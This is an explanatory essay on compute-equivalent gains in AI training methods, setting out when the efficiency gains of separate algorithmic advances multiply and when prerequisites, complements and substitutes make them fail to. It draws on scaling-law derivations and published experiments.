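# Dependent and independent algorithmic advances: when their compute-equivalent gains multiply and when they do not

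## Compute-equivalent gain and the practice of multiplying it

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures progress in methods for building AI models by how much computing a better method saves. A method with a CEG of 5 reaches a given level of performance with a fifth of the computing that the older method needed. Researchers apply CEG to very different kinds of changes, including new network architectures, new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), cleaner data and altered training recipes. An "advance" is any such change that alters performance at a given amount of computing.

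Since CEG expresses all advances in one unit, forecasters often multiply the gains from several of them to get a total. For example, they combine a doubling and a tripling into a sixfold gain. Whether this is right depends on what the separate numbers measure.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (the word fragments of the training text). In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) worked this out for OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 280 billion tokens, which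 makes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. Frontier training runs are now larger, though perhaps less so than outsiders assume. According to a December 2026 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOPs.

The most common measure of what this computing achieves is the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In *Perplexity and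 Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. The small drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 separates a fluent chatbot from a model that could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Losses are comparable only on the same text, so these figures cannot be compared with losses on web pages.

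Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Researchers who care about such abilities use benchmark scores instead, so "performance" can mean either loss or benchmark scores.

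A scaling law is a curve of performance against training compute. With loss as the measure, its usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never wholly predictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did so for a family of small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. With E set at 1.9, they found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Their curve gives a loss of about 4.7 at 10^16 FLOPs and about 4.2 at 10^17. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above E by 19 percent, so this remainder falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

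The curve assumes that developers spend each budget well. Someone who trains a huge model on too little text will land above it.

### Two ways to read a gain

Davidson and colleagues introduced CEG to compare what they called post-training enhancements, techniques such as teaching a trained model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. The published results were not directly comparable, because ten points on a mathematics benchmark, ten points on a knowledge test and a ten percent fall in perplexity might be very different achievements. So they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique.

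They start with a model trained with compute C, which reaches performance p. Adding the enhancement while keeping C fixed raises performance to p*. They then estimate C′, the compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C. If a new method needs 10^21 FLOPs to match the performance the old one reached with 5 × 10^21, its CEG is 5.

Others have since applied the measure to changes in training itself. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of an equally good but more efficient one. The paper applies this ratio to the transformer, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs to train. The basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a ratio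 of about 23.

Often nobody has trained two models that perform equally well, so researchers have to start by comparing models trained with equal compute. Davidson and colleagues did this for a "verifier", a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Its developers had found that training it on human judgments of every step, instead of on final answers alone, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. When trained on final answers alone, a model with some 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or roughly eight. The linear relationship is an assumption based on two data points, which is typical of gains that researchers estimate from other people's results.

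Both readings are easy to find on a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve for a better method lies to the left of the curve for the old one.

- At fixed performance, start from the old model and go left, at the same height, to the new curve. The distance is the saving in compute.
- At fixed compute, start from the old model and go straight up to the new curve, then right, at this new height, until the old curve reaches the same level. The distance to the right is the extra compute that the old method would have needed.

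Both readings are horizontal distances between the two curves, but they are taken at different heights. If the new curve is the old one shifted left, the distance is the same at every height and the readings agree. If the new curve is steeper, the gap might be fivefold at the lower height and eightfold at the higher, and then 5 and 8 are both correct values of the CEG. Davidson and colleagues saw this ambiguity and warned against comparing gains across the two definitions. Gundlach and colleagues remove it by writing the gain as a function of compute, so that any single CEG is the value of that function at one level of compute.

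A CEG also depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated CEGs for Toolformer, a language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its CEG was more than 20 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and arithmetic, but only 1 in translation, meaning no gain, even though its tools included a translator. Almost any technique will have a very large CEG on a benchmark where extra compute helps little, because the old curve is nearly flat and matching the technique's score with compute alone would take an enormous increase. For one combination of cleaned data and repeated sampling, a log-linear fit produced a CEG of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues rightly considered some of the values from that fit implausibly high.

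### The multiplication rule

Suppose an advance has the same gain g at every scale. Training with it on compute C then gives the loss that the old method would give on g × C, and the scaling law becomes

L(C) = E + A × (g × C)^(−α)

The exponent and the irreducible loss have not changed. If a second advance has a gain of h by itself and still has that gain when added to the first, the two together reach the loss that the original method would reach with compute g × h × C, so the total gain is g × h.

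The graph makes the multiplication rule look natural because, on a logarithmic axis, multiplying compute by a number means moving a fixed distance, and distances add. A 2x advance shifts the curve left by 0.30 units (the base-10 logarithm of 2) and a 3x advance shifts it by 0.48. Together they shift it by 0.78, the logarithm of 6. Gundlach and colleagues use the same numbers to state what they call the conventional theory, that a 2x advance and a 3x advance should together be worth 6x.

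But this picture assumes that the second advance has the same compute-equivalent gain with the first in place as it has without it. The geometry doesn't guarantee this. It depends on the two advances, and we can find out only through training runs.

Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, called the product of the individual gains what one would "naively expect", but suspected that several enhancements aimed at the same task would together fall far short of it. Their reason was mostly that the product seemed implausibly large. Gains above 20 were not rare among the techniques they surveyed, and multiplying the gains of four 20x techniques would make them equivalent to 160,000 times the training compute. They had no measurements to support the suspicion, since few studies reported the gains of enhancements both singly and in combination.

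Davidson and colleagues did multiply gains in one case, that of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning from human preferences. According to human judges, the first step improved the answers more than a 30-fold increase in scale would have, and the second more than a further 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these figures to get a combined gain of more than 3,900. This product is better supported than most because the figure of 130 came from a comparison with models that had already gone through the first step. Gains measured separately against the same old baseline lack this support for multiplying them.

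### Effective compute and compute multipliers

Forecasters use these gains to calculate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the total gain from better algorithms and data. A run of 10^25 FLOPs with methods six times as efficient as those of some reference year counts as 6 × 10^25 effective FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its newsletter that better software in effect gives a developer more compute. It adds that in the simple version of this picture, the old and new curves are parallel lines.

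In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model for simulating the economic effects of AI, projected growth depends partly on algorithmic progress. The model multiplies hardware efficiency, H, by software efficiency, S, to get effective compute per dollar. H is the number of operations per year that a dollar buys, roughly 10^18 for a leading chip priced at about $30,000. S is the number of effective FLOPs that each real FLOP is worth. From the resulting stock of effective compute, the model derives which tasks AI can take over and, ultimately, how fast the economy grows. Its developers acknowledge that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and cannot show how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

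A total such as S can be measured without multiplication, by comparing a complete old recipe with a complete new one. Estimates of total past progress often do this. People use the multiplication rule when they build the total from individual advances, either by listing known ones or by guessing how many more will arrive and how large they will be.

Developers also describe progress in such parts, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers many of them, with small ones of about 1.2x found frequently, medium ones of about 2x sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x occasionally. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model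 solves 60 percent. A 2x multiplier lowers the cost of reaching 40 percent to $5 million and the cost of reaching 60 percent to $50 million. Under the multiplication rule, a further 3x multiplier would lower the cost of reaching 40 percent to about $1.7 million.

Amodei measures his multipliers in dollars, so they are slightly broader than CEG. They include ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, some of which save time and energy without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. Those improvements lower the dollar cost but have a CEG of 1.

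He guessed that the curve was shifting by about 4x a year in total. He did not say how that total breaks down, but one 2x advance and four of 1.2x, for example, would multiply to about 4.1x. A single experiment could easily miss the difference between 1.2x and 1.1x, yet that difference has a large effect on the total. If each of the four small advances were worth only 1.1x once the others were in place, the year's gain would be 2.9x, and three such years would multiply to 25x instead of 71x.

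Multiplying compute-equivalent gains assumes that the separately measured gains still hold when developers use the advances together. This assumption can fail because of dependence on other advances, where an advance is worth more or less depending on which others are already in place. It can also fail because of dependence on compute, where an advance is worth more or less at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^18. Dependence on compute can make the product wrong even when the advances don't affect one another.

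## Independent advances: the conditions under which gains multiply

Two advances are independent if each has the same compute-equivalent gain with the other in place as without it. To check this for advances X and Y, developers would pick a target loss and measure the training compute they need to reach it with the old method, with X added, with Y added, and with both added.

Suppose the old method needs 600 units of compute, X alone brings this down to 300, and Y alone brings it down to 200. X has a gain of 2 and Y a gain of 3. The gain of Y on top of X is 300 divided by whatever the two need together. If they need 100 units, Y is worth 3x either way and the joint gain is 6x. If they need 133, Y is worth only 2.25x once X is in place, and the joint gain is 4.5x. Writing g for the gain at the chosen loss, X and Y are independent when

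g(X and Y) = g(X) × g(Y)

The log gains of independent advances therefore add. If X leaves the gain of Y unchanged, then Y also leaves the gain of X unchanged, because both statements reduce to this equation.

All four measurements have to be at the same loss. An advance may give a 3x gain in small runs and a 5x gain in large ones and still satisfy the equation at every loss. Its gain then depends on compute but not on the other advance.

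For the gains from three or more advances to multiply, each gain has to stay the same whichever of the others are in place. Checking pairs is not enough, because three 2x advances could give 4x in every pair but only 5x together, instead of 8x. Ten advances form 45 pairs but 1,024 combinations in total, far more than anyone is likely to train.

### Measuring how far the product misses

The interaction factor is the joint gain divided by the product of the separate gains. In the example with a joint gain of 4.5x, the factor is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Independent advances have an interaction factor of 1. A forecaster who knows the factor can multiply it by the product of the separate gains to get the joint gain.

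The share of log gain realised is the logarithm of the joint gain divided by the logarithm of the product of the individual gains. Here it is log 4.5 / log 6, or 84 percent. A sixfold gain equals 2.58 doublings of compute, and the two advances together deliver 2.17.

The two measures can give very different impressions. Two advances of 1.2x each should multiply to 1.44x. With the same interaction factor of 0.75, they give 1.08x, which is only 21 percent of the expected log gain. An interaction factor therefore means little without the size of the gains, and the share is the better measure for comparing a pair of large advances with a pair of small ones. The share becomes useless when the expected product is close to 1, because its denominator, the log of that product, is then close to zero.

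### A case in which multiplication is exact

The scaling law L(C) does not account for how developers split their compute between a larger model and more text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) point out that, taken literally, the law implies that a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens should do as well as a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

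Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula that keeps the two apart. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues list the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is C = 6ND, and developers choose the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C.

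Now suppose that one advance makes each parameter count as a parameters, and another makes each token count as b tokens. With both in place, the loss is

L = E + A / (aN)^α + B / (bD)^β

Let N' = aN and D' = bD. In terms of N' and D', this is the original formula, but the budget is now 6N'D' = ab × 6ND = abC. Developers with both advances and compute C therefore face the same problem as developers with the old method and compute abC, and they reach the same lowest loss. The joint gain is ab at every level of compute. Setting b to 1 shows that the parameter advance alone has a gain of a, and setting a to 1 shows that the data advance alone has a gain of b, so the gains multiply exactly.

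With a = 2, b = 3 and the fitted constants, these are the cheapest ways to reach a loss of about 2.175:

| Method | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4.1 billion | 244 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 1 |
| Parameter advance | 2.05 billion | 244 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 2 |
| Data advance | 4.1 billion | 81 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 3 |
| Both | 2.05 billion | 81 billion | 1 × 10^21 | 6 |

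The reductions in loss don't simply add up, even though the two advances are perfectly independent. If developers use the full 6 × 10^21 FLOPs each time, the parameter advance alone lowers the loss by 0.049 and the data advance alone lowers it by 0.075. Together they lower it by 0.117, which is less than the sum of 0.124. Anyone who compared only the losses might wrongly conclude that the advances interfere with each other.

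Some real techniques come close to this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), storing a model's weights with fewer bits has the same effect on the loss as removing some of the parameters, and the fraction removed depends only on the number of bits. *QuEST* (2025), which introduces a method for training with very few bits, also treats precision as a factor that multiplies N. For data, Hoffmann and colleagues cite work in which letting models look up passages in a text collection effectively increased the number of training tokens about tenfold.

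### What the result rests on

The derivation holds the exponents α and β fixed. If an advance raises either one, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with compute, so multiplying gains measured in small runs underestimates the combined gain in a large run. If an advance lowers an exponent, multiplying them overestimates it.

The loss floor E must also stay fixed. If an advance lowers E, its compute-equivalent gain grows as the loss approaches the old floor, so multiplying gains measured in small runs again underestimates the combined gain in large ones. Below the old floor the gain is undefined, because the old method cannot reach that loss with any amount of compute. When two advances both lower E and their gains are measured at the same loss, the product overestimates their combined gain. For example, with Chinchilla's exponents and a loss 0.5 above the old floor, an advance that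 lowers E by 0.05 has a gain of 1.86x. Two such advances together give 3.28x, slightly less than the product of 3.46x.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that E should vary between datasets but not between models. They fitted E for a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network), and all three values were close to 1.9. So the assumption that E stays the same looks safer for changes of architecture than for changes of data.

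Developers also need enough fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that had not used up the available text, and a model learns less from a token it has already seen. The gains from a parameter advance and a data advance still multiply when text is short, provided that both gains are measured in runs with the same shortage. The parameter advance's gain is still a, while the data advance's gain is greater than b because that advance also relieves the shortage.

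Two data advances become substitutes when data is scarce. Suppose developers have half the tokens they would ideally use to reach some loss, and repeating tokens does not help. An advance that makes each token as useful as two then gives a 2.43x compute-equivalent gain. A second such advance would also give 2.43x alone, but gives only 2x once the first has ended the shortage. Together they give 4.85x, less than the 5.88x obtained by multiplying their separate gains. A forecaster who had measured both advances when text was plentiful would instead underestimate the combined gain as 4x.

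Finally, developers have to re-divide their compute between model size and text after each advance. With both advances from the table and the full 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, the best model size rises from 4.1 to 4.6 billion parameters and the best amount of text falls from 244 to 217 billion tokens. The shift is small, but ignoring it distorts the separate gains. If developers keep the old model size and amount of text, the parameter advance appears to be worth 1.91x, the data advance 2.78x and the two together 5.97x. The joint gain exceeds the 5.32x product of the separate gains, so the advances look like complements. Either advance alone leaves model size and text out of balance, and adding the other restores most of the balance. Two parameter advances of 2x would make the imbalance worse, and their joint gain of 3.36x would fall short of the 3.66x product of their separate gains.

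Other advances move the best split between model size and training data much further. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Their exponents are similar to those of ordinary models, but for a given compute budget they should be smaller than Chinchilla's rule prescribes and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. Gopher, an earlier language model, missed its best split by a similar factor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for its budget would have been four times smaller and trained on four times as many tokens. Under the fitted exponents, such an imbalance raises the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 1.8. Many advances save no more than that, so a good one tested at the wrong split could appear to save nothing.

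Davidson and colleagues' definition of CEG includes the best split, because it requires developers to train optimally both with and without the advance. They acknowledge that the published results available to them rarely meet this condition.

### Why separate components do not guarantee independence

In the derivation, an advance in the model and an advance in the data are independent because compute is the product of N and D, and each advance multiplies one of them by a fixed number. This does not show that advances are independent whenever they act on different things.

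When two advances reduce the compute used by separate parts of a model, and those parts add up to the total, the joint gain is larger than the product of the individual gains. Suppose half of a model's training compute goes to its attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and half to its other layers. One advance halves the compute used by attention without affecting the loss. Out of 100 units of compute, 75 remain, a gain of 1.33x. Another advance cuts the compute used by the other layers to a third. On its own, it leaves 67 units, a gain of 1.5x. With both in place, 42 units remain, so the joint gain is 2.4x, while the product is only 2x. Neither advance changes how the other works, but each gives a larger gain when the other is in place because the part it reduces is then a larger share of the total.

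The derivation also assumes that a stays at 2 when the data advance is added, which no formula can establish. If a new architecture's gain comes from handling messy text well, cleaning the text will remove some of that gain. An optimizer's gain can also depend on the architecture, even though the two are different components. Gundlach and colleagues note that the optimizer Adam saves compute for transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

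Two advances can act on the same component and still be independent. If one doubles the effective number of parameters and the other doubles it again, their combined gain is 4x, the product of their separate gains.

Fitting the Chinchilla formula with and without an advance shows which term the advance acts on. This takes more runs than fitting a curve of loss against compute because, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains, researchers need near-optimal results across a broad range of model sizes and amounts of data, not only at the best split between them for each compute budget. The fit can still only show how the advance behaves alongside the methods used in those runs.

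### Progress as growth in effective parameters, data and compute

Estimates of past progress often assume the same kind of advance. Researchers call an advance parameter-augmenting, data-augmenting or compute-augmenting if it affects performance the way more parameters, data or compute would.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this idea to models that classify images. In their formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Each is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant yearly rate, and the formula's exponents stay fixed. They estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. They could not distinguish the growth in effective data from zero. They assumed a constant rate because they had few models to work with,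 and they warned readers not to conclude that the real pace had been constant.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, starting from the Chinchilla formula. They used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and replaced N and D with

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and n and d are yearly growth rates. This is the earlier substitution with a and b rising over time, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They could not tell from the data whether progress had mainly augmented parameters or training data. Neither rate was statistically distinguishable from zero, though their combined effect was. The uncertainty about the split hardly matters for the total, because the compute saving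 depends only on the product of the two factors.

Ho and colleagues also tested most of the assumptions behind the formula:

- Their preferred version has no irreducible loss. Adding one changed the doubling time to 8.8 months.
- Requiring the best split between parameters and data changed it to 8.6 months.
- Counting repeated passes over the same text made more of a difference, with central estimates from 3.5 to 9.2 months depending on the method.
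- When they let the exponents drift over time as well, the formula predicted unseen models about as well as before, and most of the progress still appeared in the growth factors.

These checks make the total more credible, but they cannot show whether individual advances multiply, because the formula has no term for any particular advance. It gives every model from a given year the same factor, regardless of its size or which new methods its developers used. That factor already includes the effects of any complementarity or substitution among those methods.

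Independence becomes a substantive assumption when Ho and colleagues single out one advance, the transformer. They assume it reduces both loss terms by the same proportion, which they estimate at 4.6 percent. This corresponds to a gain of 7.2x at 10^25 FLOPs and 6.6x at 10^22. The gain is nearly the same at both scales largely because of the form of the equation. Reducing both terms by a fixed proportion is equivalent to multiplying N and D by constants, which gives the same gain at every scale if developers split compute optimally between N and D.

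The proportion is also the same in every year, so the formula treats the transformer as independent of all the period's other progress. On this basis, Ho and colleagues divide the logarithm of 7 by the logarithm of 20,000 and credit the transformer with about 20 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If some of the later advances work only in transformers, their gains are partly due to the transformer too, and no single percentage describes its contribution.

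## Dependent advances: prerequisites, complements and substitutes

When one advance depends on another, their combined gain can differ from the product of their separate gains. It is larger for complements, which have an interaction factor above 1, and smaller for substitutes, which have a factor below 1. Each factor describes only one pair in one experiment, so a forecaster has to know what makes advances dependent to guess how an untested pair will behave.

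### Advances that need an earlier one

Some advances cannot be used without another. Rotary position encoding, which gives a transformer information about word order, requires an attention layer. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information flows between them. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match also reflects the distance between the two tokens. An LSTM has no queries or keys to rotate, and it already captures word order because it reads the tokens one after another.

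Techniques that reduce the memory or compute attention uses have the same prerequisite. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting the parallel heads of an attention layer share their keys and values. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, the compute used by full attention grows with the square of the text's length n, because every token interacts with every earlier one. LSTMs don't have this quadratic growth. An early form of sparse attention compares each token with only about √n others, so its compute grows as n√n.

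Mixture-of-experts doesn't require a transformer, though developers usually use it in one. It replaces the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process any given token. Sanderson and colleagues note that the idea had proved useful in smaller models before developers scaled transformers up.

Process-based feedback, in which humans grade each step of a solution, gave a mathematics verifier a gain of about 8x, but a system gets this gain only if it uses a verifier to rate candidate solutions. In the original verification method, a language model writes 100 candidate solutions and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier, so Davidson and colleagues gave verification a CEG of more than 26. The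 8x that Lightman and colleagues added in 2023 is a gain over a verifier trained only on final answers, which can be correct by luck even when the reasoning is faulty.

If Y needs X, their joint gain is, by definition, exactly X's gain multiplied by Y's gain on top of X. By this rule, verification and process-based feedback would together give a gain of more than 200x if their individual gains had been measured on the same base model. Y's gain does not apply where X is missing, so a forecast for a successor to the transformer that does not use attention cannot include the gain from rotary encoding.

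### Complements: one advance removes an obstacle to another

More often, an advance works alone but works better once another is in place. The standard example is high learning rates, which work better with normalization. The learning rate sets how far an optimizer moves the parameters at each step. A higher rate can speed up training, but steps that are too large overshoot and the loss rises. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size.

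Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleGPT*, explain the connection through the curvature of the loss. For plain gradient descent, the learning rate η has to satisfy

η ≤ 2/β

where β is the largest curvature the optimizer can meet. In a layer without normalization, the curvature grows with the square of the size of the layer's weights, which tend to grow during training. Normalizing the layer's output removes this dependence, so β stays lower and η can be higher. Chen and colleagues actually train with an Adam-type optimizer, to which the formula does not strictly apply, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

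Their experiments are consistent with this. They added normalization of the queries and keys to a model with about a billion parameters that already normalized the input of each layer. The extra normalization barely helped at a learning rate of 0.0002, but the benefit was clearly larger at 0.002, where the original model had trouble converging.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured a similar pair, with a gate in place of normalization. The gate multiplies each output of an attention layer by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. They trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and narrowed the feed-forward layers of the gated models to keep the number of parameters equal. These are the resulting perplexities (lower is better):

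| Model | Learning rate 0.0053 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 7.363 | training diverged |
| With gate | 7.101 | 7.078 |

The gate and the higher learning rate are complementary, because the higher rate ruins the model without the gate but helps a little with it. More than nine tenths of the joint improvement, however, comes from adding the gate at the lower rate. In shorter runs of 400 billion tokens, the higher rate slightly raised the gated model's perplexity, from 7.288 to 7.325, although several benchmark scores improved. The evidence that the gate prevents failure at the higher rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the higher rate benefits the gated model.

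Qiu and colleagues also tested "sandwich" normalization, which normalizes the output of each layer as well as its input. In the shorter runs at a learning rate of 0.008, it cut the ungated model's perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407. Almost all of that improvement disappears when the baseline is properly tuned, because the same model without sandwich normalization reached 7.421 at a rate of 0.004.

Whether a higher learning rate counts as an advance depends partly on how gains are attributed. If developers retune the rate for every model they compare, they count any benefit from a higher rate as part of the gain from whatever made that rate possible. The complementarity then no longer appears in the list of advances, although the total gain is the same.

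### Substitutes: both advances relieve the same bottleneck

Two advances are substitutes when the first reduces the gain from the second. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a clear case among models that use linear attention, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The simplest version, gated linear attention, lets the old contents of the memory fade and adds information from each new token. A more elaborate version, Gated DeltaNet, uses a "delta rule" that looks up what the memory already returns for the new token's key and writes only the correction.

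Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both. A Canon layer mixes the numbers that represent a token with those of the three tokens before it, and increases the parameter count by less than 0.2 percent. The table gives the results after a trillion tokens of training, where "neither" means gated linear attention without Canon layers.

| Measure | Parameters | Neither | Delta rule only | Canon only | Both |
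|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 13 benchmarks | 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| | 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| | 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 1.3 billion | 14.04 | 13.76 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| | 3 billion | 11.47 | 11.35 | 11.14 | 11.16 |
| | 8 billion | 9.47 | 9.38 | 9.22 | 9.20 |

In the smallest models, the delta rule adds 1.1 points without Canon layers and nothing with them. The delta rule also reduces the gain from Canon layers, which add 2.8 points to gated linear attention but only 1.4 to Gated DeltaNet. At 8 billion parameters, the benchmark differences are too small to be very informative, but the delta rule lowers perplexity by 0.09 without Canon layers and by only 0.02 with them. The two models with Canon layers also have nearly identical training loss curves.

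Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what the delta rule adds is short-range mixing between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers supply more directly. This is an inference from the scores, not from an inspection of what the memory stores. An exception is MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on which the largest Gated DeltaNet model keeps a one-point lead even when both models have Canon layers.

The same advance can require one advance and be partly replaceable by another. Rotary encoding requires attention, and Canon layers can partly replace rotary encoding because they provide some of the same information about the positions of nearby tokens. Allen-Zhu's transformers with Canon layers therefore apply rotary encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions.

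Two perfect substitutes together give only the gain of the better one. Some pairs give less, because one advance interferes with the other. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ways to get more out of a limited amount of text, including offset prediction, which trains the model to predict tokens further ahead than the next one. Offset prediction alone lowered the loss from 4.015 to 3.890. Also masking 5 percent of the input tokens raised the loss to 3.937, and masking 15 percent raised it to 4.004, which erased nearly all of the gain. Corrupted input seems to disrupt the harder prediction task.

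Offset prediction did combine well with training on reversed text, where the loss fell to 3.841. The paper calls this pair synergistic, but two advances can work better together than either does alone and still be substitutes in the sense used here. For example, a 2x advance and a 3x advance are substitutes if they give 4.5x together, because their gains would multiply to 6x if they were independent.

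### How shares of cost create both effects

Savings on separate parts of a model have already provided one case of complements that arise from arithmetic alone. Substitutes can arise in the same way. Suppose attention takes 30 percent of the cost of training and the feed-forward layers take 70 percent. An advance that makes either part five times cheaper, without changing the loss, has these effects:

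| Change | Attention | Feed-forward | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1x |
| Attention 5x cheaper | 6 | 70 | 76 | 1.32x |
| Feed-forward 5x cheaper | 30 | 14 | 44 | 2.27x |
| Both 5x cheaper | 6 | 14 | 20 | 5x |
| Attention 5x cheaper, twice over | 1.2 | 70 | 71.2 | 1.40x |

The separate gains of the attention and feed-forward advances multiply to 2.99x, but the joint gain is 5x. Multiplying the gains treats each advance as saving a fixed percentage of total compute. The attention advance saves 24 of the original 100 units, so at the same percentage it would save only 10.6 of the 44 units that remain after the feed-forward advance. It actually still saves all 24 units, which is more than half of the remaining compute.

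If two advances save fractions x and y of the original compute on separate parts of the computation, the fraction remaining is 1 − x − y. If their gains multiplied, the fraction remaining would be (1 − x)(1 − y), which is larger by xy. The combined gain from savings on separate parts is therefore always larger than the product of the individual gains.

Successive reductions in the compute used by the same part of a model give less than the product of their separate gains. If attention uses 30 units of compute and the feed-forward layers use 70, two successive fivefold reductions in attention compute give a gain of 1.40x, compared with 1.73x if their separate gains multiplied. After the first reduction, attention uses only 6 units, so the second saves 4.8 units rather than the 18.2 needed to reach 1.73x. Even eliminating attention compute entirely would give a gain of only 1.43x, because the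 feed-forward layers would still use 70 units. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

A third advance can change the value of the second attention saving. With expensive feed-forward layers, that saving is worth only 1.07x. If the feed-forward layers have also become five times cheaper, attention is back to 30 percent of total compute and the saving is worth 1.32x. Multiplying the separate gains of all three advances gives 3.9x, which underestimates their combined gain of 6.6x even though the two attention advances are substitutes for each other.

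The shares also depend on the training recipe. Full attention uses more compute per token in long texts, so it takes a larger share of the total when developers train on longer ones. If that share were 70 percent, making attention five times more efficient would give an overall gain of 2.27x instead of 1.32x. More efficient attention and training on longer texts are therefore complements.

### Fit between optimizers and architectures

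Advances can also depend on each other because they work well together, even when no one has clearly identified a compute requirement or bottleneck that they share. Optimizers are the best-known example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every parameter. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter using its recent gradients, which indicate the direction to move it. RMSProp makes a similar adjustment but lacks Adam's momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths the direction of each step.

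Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67x gain from using an Adam-type optimizer instead of carefully configured SGD in a small transformer. Yet most of the strongest LSTM systems of the 2010s used RMSProp or plain SGD. Gundlach and colleagues compare using an older optimizer in a newer architecture to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

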